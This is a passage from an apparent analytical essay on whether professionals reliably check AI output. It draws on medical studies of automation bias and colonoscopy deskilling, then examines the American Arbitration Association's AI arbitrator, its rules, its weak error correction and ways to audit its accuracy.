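Many organisations expect a professional to catch the mistakes that a machine doesn't flag. Sánchez's review gives reasons to doubt that this will always work. In one experiment, people reading mammograms were much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong. In another, a model's bad advice still misled doctors trained in how AI works.

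Professionals can also fail to benefit from correct advice. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which doctors worked from written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, and real patients don't arrive as written cases, but the trial gives reason to doubt that a doctor and a machine together will always do at least as well as the better of the two.

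Relying on a machine may also weaken the skills a doctor needs to check it. Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In a trial with 685 patients, software that pointed out possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in a separate study, the detection rate of doctors working *without* the software fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after it became routine at their hospitals.

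This second study had no control group, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further research, not as proof. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a report on a later trial, also describes evidence on the question as still scarce, and adds that recent studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on how much the software helps.

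Even if both figures were right, a hospital wouldn't necessarily be worse off. Suppose the same doctors found adenomas in 14 more patients per 100 with the software and in six fewer without it. The hospital would find more overall if it used the software in more than 30% of colonoscopies. The patients who lost out would be those examined without it, because the software was down or their doctor had moved to a clinic that couldn't afford it.

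Loss of skill could also distort later comparisons. A program that finds adenomas in 25% of patients would do worse than doctors who find them in 28%. If those doctors' rate dropped to 22%, the same program would do better than them without having improved. A hospital can avoid this by recording how well its doctors do before it introduces a program, and by having them work without it from time to time.

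### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced a system that drafts decisions in real disputes. The association is a US non-profit that provides arbitration, in which the parties have a private decision-maker settle their dispute instead of a court. Volokh suggested trying AI judges in arbitration first, and Posner has raised the possibility that they will catch on there before the courts.

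The system began with construction disputes between two parties, and the association has since opened it to commercial disputes. It takes only cases that an arbitrator can decide from documents, so nobody has to judge whether a witness is lying. The association trained it on examples labelled by experts and on its arbitrators' past decisions, of which there were more than 1,500 according to Travers Smith's *AI arbitrators*.

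Both sides have to agree to use the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator. Otherwise the case goes to ordinary arbitration. Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), they consent to "have the AI Arbitrator make a preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator then reviews and makes final. Filing a claim costs $2,500.

The parties submit their arguments and evidence. The AI summarises them, and the parties can correct the summaries. The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association's list, though a party can object on grounds such as bias. The AI then analyses the main issues and drafts an award with brief reasons. The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft, then signs the result. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator*, which describes the service for customers, the parties never see the draft or the analysis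 behind it.

The customer page also says that the AI "does not make case decisions on its own". That is true in that no award counts until a person signs it. But the arbitrator starts from a finished analysis and a proposed result, and the mammogram readers did badly in that situation when the AI was wrong. The award is also normally due within five working days of the deadline for the parties' comments. An arbitrator who read the documents and reached a provisional view before opening the draft would be a much better check, though this would take up some of the time the system is meant to save.

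The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* says that the human arbitrator is ultimately responsible for catching the AI's errors. In practice, a losing party can do little about an error the arbitrator missed. The rules allow corrections after the award only for slips such as typing mistakes and wrong sums, and the parties agree not to hold the association or the arbitrator liable or call them as witnesses. Human arbitrators commonly have similar protection in cases without AI, but these terms leave the parties with nearly all the risk of a bad AI draft that nobody fixes.

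Going to court may not help either. Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration* describes *LaPaglia v. Valve Corp.*, in which a customer of the games company Valve alleged that the arbitrator in an ordinary arbitration had relied so heavily on AI that he had "outsourced his adjudicative role". The court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether he had done so or whether it would have mattered.

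Two construction companies with lawyers can weigh these risks against a lower bill. Consent would mean less for an employee who had to accept the system in a job contract. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the association expects to expand into consumer and employment disputes.

The association advertises cases that finish 20–25% faster and savings of at least 35%. It was already giving these figures in October 2025, before the system opened, so they began as test results. Quinn Emanuel's *What Is the AI Arbitrator?* (2026) reports that the system had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides must consent. The figures also don't show whether the awards are right.

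The association could find out more by having a second arbitrator decide a random sample of cases from the documents, without seeing the AI's work. Suppose two arbitrators working separately choose the same winner in 85% of cases. If awards from the AI system matched the second arbitrator's choice about as often, a company would have some reason to think that the cheaper process was no less accurate. If they matched in only 70% of cases, the company would know roughly how much accuracy it was giving up for the lower price.
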